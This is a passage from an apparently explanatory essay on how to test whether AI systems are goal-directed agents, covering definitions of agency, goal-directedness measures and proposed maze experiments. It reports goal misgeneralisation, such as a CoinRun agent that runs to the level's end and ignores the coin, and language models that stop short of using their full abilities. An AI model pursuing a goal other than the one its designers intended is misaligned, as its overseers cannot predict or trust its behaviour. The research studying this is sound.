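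Under Butlin's account, training the language model only to predict the next word would not make it an agent, but training it by reward on tasks with many steps would. A harness might also be enough if it lets the model predict the results of its actions, evaluate them and choose accordingly. Butlin accepts that a similar hypothetical chatbot is capable of instrumental action. As for self-set goals, the model's main goal comes from the prompt, but it often chooses its own subgoals.

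| Account | Puzzle solver (HRM) | HRM-Agent | Graph explorer | Language model in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: the intentional stance is useful | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues: a goal explains the behaviour better than a device does | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: it would adapt if its actions had different effects | No | No, but its training process is an agent | Disputed | Yes |
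| Butlin: it learned to act for the sake of later reward | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed, depends on training |
| Chan and colleagues: degree of agency | Low | Moderate | Low to moderate | High |
| Self-set goals | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Rehak: own intention, conscious decision and responsibility | No | No | No | No |

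## Which observations support a claim of agency

Under any definition of agency, most observations of a system fit several explanations. A system that reaches the goal of a maze may have learned how the maze works, or it may be repeating a stored list of moves. The table lists kinds of evidence from weak to strong, based on how many rival explanations each rules out.

| Observation | Claim it supports | Rival explanations it leaves open |
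|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | The system can find or recall a solution. | Stored answers, or a solver that never acts |
| Success in a familiar environment | Its policy works there. | A memorised policy or a replayed list of moves |
| Success in a new environment | Its policy works beyond its training. | Systematic search, hints in the harness, or a fixed reflex that happens to suit both environments |
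| Recovery after the rules change | Its choices depend on what its actions do. | Search that starts again, or training on the same change |
| A shift in behaviour when the reward changes | Its choices depend on how things turn out. | A reaction to a cue that moved with the reward, or a reflex such as "switch after a failure" |
| An internal intervention that changes actions as predicted | The altered state helps cause the actions. | A state that belongs to a reflex and not to a plan |

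Success in a familiar environment is weak evidence of agency. ARC Prize showed this with a program that scored 100% on the public games by repeating human moves. A stored list of moves cannot explain success in a new environment, but search or a simple reflex can. The graph explorer finished a hidden game by search alone, and a program that keeps a wall on its left gets through many mazes that are new to it.

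A system's recovery from a change is good evidence of agency only if the change breaks the rule that a simpler system would use. For example, a wall-following program still works after someone moves a wall, because its rule doesn't depend on the map, but it fails if someone swaps its left and right keys.

Even a response to reward can be a reflex. For example, when two options give a reward with probability 0.4 and 0.6, a simple rule is to repeat an option after a reward and switch after a failure. In the long run, this rule picks the better option 60% of the time and averages 0.52 rewards per choice. If the experimenters flip the feedback, so that rewards appear as failures and failures as rewards, it picks the worse option 60% of the time and averages 0.48 actual rewards. The shift is in the right direction, although the rule uses only the last result. A learner that used its whole history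 would shift from near 0.6 to near 0.4, so the size of the shift matters as well as its direction.

Internal interventions come last because they test a cause directly. For example, changing the Sokoban agent's plan changed its route. They can't replace the other tests, because changing the wall-following program's record of whether there is a wall on its left would also change its next move as predicted, even though that program has no plan. A strong claim of agency needs several kinds of evidence about the same system.

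### Competent action toward the wrong goal

A capable system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers assume, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end. Watching the agent on more training levels could not have revealed this, because both goals produce the same behaviour there.

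The agent's behaviour also fitted the goal "go to the end wall", so Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Different parts of an agent can therefore fit different goals, and measuring one part may mislead an observer about the agent's behaviour.

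More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a separate term, goal misspecification, for cases where the goal people give a system is a poor stand-in for what they want.

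Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' distinction between agents and devices. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward but its behaviour is better explained as that of an agent pursuing a goal than as that of a device. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that each of three policies was an agent. It was 0.9999 for a policy that found the goal wherever it was, 0.9999 for one that kept going to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. A high probability of agency therefore doesn't show whether the agent has the intended goal.

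*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. This matters in CoinRun because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives another formal definition, which requires the agent to be capable in both the training environment and the new one. This requirement distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of ability.

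A newer study looks at which goals agents acquire when training leaves several open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some learned a single goal, and others learned one goal and then a second. The agents then entered mazes with two objects, in 276 different pairings, and Brown and Young recorded which object each agent reached first. They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

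$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the rest. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training never required any. They also kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, so someone who knew only the latest training goal would have misjudged what an agent would seek.

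Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in theirs, where an agent that had learned to seek a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so an observer can't safely guess which feature an agent has learned to seek. Consistent preferences are also weaker evidence of agency than they may seem, because a reflex that steers toward whatever looks most like the training goal would produce them too.

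### How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system is pursuing a given goal. It expresses the goal as a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each outcome.

A perfect agent would be a poor model of a real one, so they consider every level of success. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions about the system beyond its level of success. The set $\Pi_U$ contains all these policies. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the predictive accuracy of the best policy in the set, minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

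$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under study, $D$ ranges over its decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options at $D$.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For a single choice, the policies in $\Pi_U$ have the form

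$$\pi_\beta(\text{toward}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more competent mouse. The best match is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$, while random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because consistent avoidance is just as predictable.

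The scores add up over decisions. In the maze with a door, an agent that took the only ten-move route, choosing among four keys at each move, would score $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.9$.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a grid world with a cliff along one edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score did not fall with every increase in goal size, as it was 18.9 for four squares. When they used a program to search for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal route led to the nearest goal squares whatever the size of the goal.

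A low MEG score can be misleading. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's actual reward but 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. This is likely because MEG matches policies by their average reward, and occasional falls from the cliff brought this policy's average close to that of a far more random one.

A high score doesn't establish interactive agency either. MEG also applies to single decisions, so a solver that always filled 50 empty Sudoku squares correctly would score $50 \ln 9 \approx 110$ without acting on any environment. MEG also depends only on behaviour in the conditions tested, so a program that replays a fixed list of moves scores the same 13.9 as an agent that understands the maze, as long as the maze doesn't change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also measuring MEG after changing the environment, but left this for later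 work.

### What a model does compared with what it can do

A model may fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing abilities one at a time and then in combination. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

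where $R_\pi$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices achieve, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, then used its errors to simulate 10,000 towers. Random towers average 15 cm, and perfect choices among five blocks would average 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring ability should get it to 17 cm and it reaches 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 cm over random instead of 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is $1.5 / 2 = 0.75$.

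Most of the eight models tested, all released by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025 or before, fell short of using their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close, but seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short.

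The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests a stable trait, but the tests covered only one simple block world. The method also assumes that a model can combine its abilities. Finally, training may have given a model another goal, such as finishing quickly, but the goal-directedness (GD) score measures only how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt.

Persistence can also come from habit, which psychologists distinguish from goal-directed behaviour because habits barely change with the value of the result. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, which an observer who only counted measurements could mistake for diligence.

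### A 2026 test of behaviour and internal maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used several kinds of evidence to evaluate one language model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved to a goal one step at a time. Its share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 67% on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model having a habit of favouring one direction.

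The experimenters then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behavior in an agent they rewarded for opening chests, which went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data, but they did not test this.

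A small network trained to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. The paper takes this as a sign that many errors came from a faulty map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is weaker than the 58% figure suggests. The real grid was a better guide to the model's behaviour, since about 87% of its moves were optimal there, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. With only four possible moves, a wrong move will also often suit an inaccurate map by chance.

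Arghal and colleagues' intervention on the model's activations was inconclusive. They replaced some activations with those from a grid in which the goal or the model's position had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either where the text describes the grid or just before the action. Replacing every layer of the grid's description is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the decoded map. The interventions in the Sokoban experiments provide much stronger evidence.

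### One test that combines three changes

A test in the maze with a door can cover most of these kinds of evidence. The short route takes ten moves and the long one sixteen. The agent sees its own position, the squares next to it, the position of a flag, and its last reward. The view must be narrow because HRM-Agent did equally well with and without carried state when it could see every door. Before the test, the flag and the reward always share a square and the door stays open. The agent's weights are fixed, and its state carries over from one trip to the next.

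Once a system reliably reaches the goal in ten moves, the experimenters make three changes, with normal trips in between:

1. **Swap two controls.** The left key now moves the agent right, and the right key moves it left.
2. **Move the reward.** It goes to another square, and the flag stays where it was.
3. **Reset the carried state.** The door is now shut for pairs of trips. In half of the pairs, the experimenters erase the agent's state between the first trip and the second.

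Three kinds of system could have done equally well before the changes. One replays a fixed plan, pressing the same ten keys on every trip. A reactive policy chooses each key from the current observation alone, and an adapting agent chooses keys based on what has happened so far.

| Change | Replayed plan | Reactive policy | Adapting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | Presses the same keys and ends up in the wrong place | Presses the wrong key at the same square on every trip and gets stuck | Makes a mistake or two, then corrects its keys, and soon needs ten moves again |
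| Reward moved | Goes to the old square every time | Follows the flag to the old square every time | Goes to the old square, searches, and later goes straight to the new one |
| Door shut, state kept | Runs into the door and ends up in the wrong place | Turns away, loses sight of the door and goes back to it | Takes 28 moves on the first trip and 16 on the second |
| Door shut, state reset between trips | Behaves as it did without the reset | Behaves as it did without the reset | Takes 28 moves on both trips |

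The figure of 28 comes from six moves to the doorway, six back to the start, and sixteen along the long route.

A searcher such as the graph explorer could also recover from the swapped controls, but it records what each key does in each situation, so it would have to test the keys again at every new square. An agent that has revised its idea of the controls makes the mistake only once. After finding that the left key moves it right, it should also use the right key correctly on the first try. There are 24 ways to assign four keys to four directions, so the experimenters can use assignments that never occurred in training.

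The second change needs a matching test in which the flag moves and the reward stays. This test distinguishes a system that follows the flag from one that always goes to the same place, as the "go right" agent in CoinRun did. Another control is to withhold the reward signal at the new square. If the agent still learns to go there, something other than reward must be guiding it.

Besides erasing the agent's state, the experimenters can copy it from a trip with swapped keys into a trip with normal keys. If that state contains what the agent learned about the controls, the agent should press the wrong key at its first sideways move. For comparison, they also insert a random state of similar size, because random changes diverted the Sokoban agent too. For a language model, the state includes the conversation, its notes and any hidden reasoning that the harness keeps. The harness must stay the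 same throughout.

A system that fails may still have some of the necessary abilities, so Everitt and colleagues' approach is useful. When a language model fails, the experimenters can tell it that the keys are swapped. If it then walks straight to the goal, it could navigate with the new controls but had not discovered them. HRM-Agent would probably behave like the reactive policy after the first two changes, because its training included neither.

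### Whether behaviour can ever settle the question

A huge table that listed the right key for every possible history would pass the behavioural parts of this test, so critics conclude that behaviour alone can never establish agency. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even by looking inside a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and may want it now or later. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do. In their view, a measure such as MEG shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

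*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a related limit. Even if an agent is competent and always chooses what it believes is best, records of its behaviour can fit several world models. In the paper's example, a medical AI knows exactly what two treatments do for its usual patients. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models fit all the records equally well, but the first treatment is better for these patients under one model and the second is better under the other.

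The same proof also shows when an observer can rule out a choice. Suppose trips end after 12 moves, so that the long route always fails, and the experimenters plan to wedge the door open. The agent must prefer the short route if

$$P_{\text{short}}(\text{open, success}) + P_{\text{long}}(\text{open, failure}) > 1,$$

where both probabilities come from earlier trips. If the door was open on 80% of those trips and the short route then always worked, the sum is 1.6, which rules out the long route. If the door was open on only 40% of them, the sum is 0.8 and either choice remains possible. The agent might believe, for example, that the short route fails on days when the door would normally be shut, even if someone holds it open.

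Experimenters can wedge a door open and see what the agent does, rather than rely on old records. This settles the question for the cases they test, and if they choose those cases at random, a stored table is unlikely to have the right entries by luck. There are $4^{28}$ (about $7 \times 10^{16}$) possible sequences of 28 key presses. A table that size is logically possible, but it is not a serious explanation for the behavior of a network as small as HRM-Agent.

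How much the objection matters also depends on the claim. Interactive agency is a claim about behaviour, so even the huge table would qualify. A training record, unlike behaviour, can show whether the system learned its actions through reward, as Butlin requires. None of these tests addresses whether it decides consciously, as Rehak requires.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that someone can always describe a goal in more detail than the last experiment tested. But an observer only needs to separate goals that would lead to different actions in the situations where people plan to use the system. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to do this.
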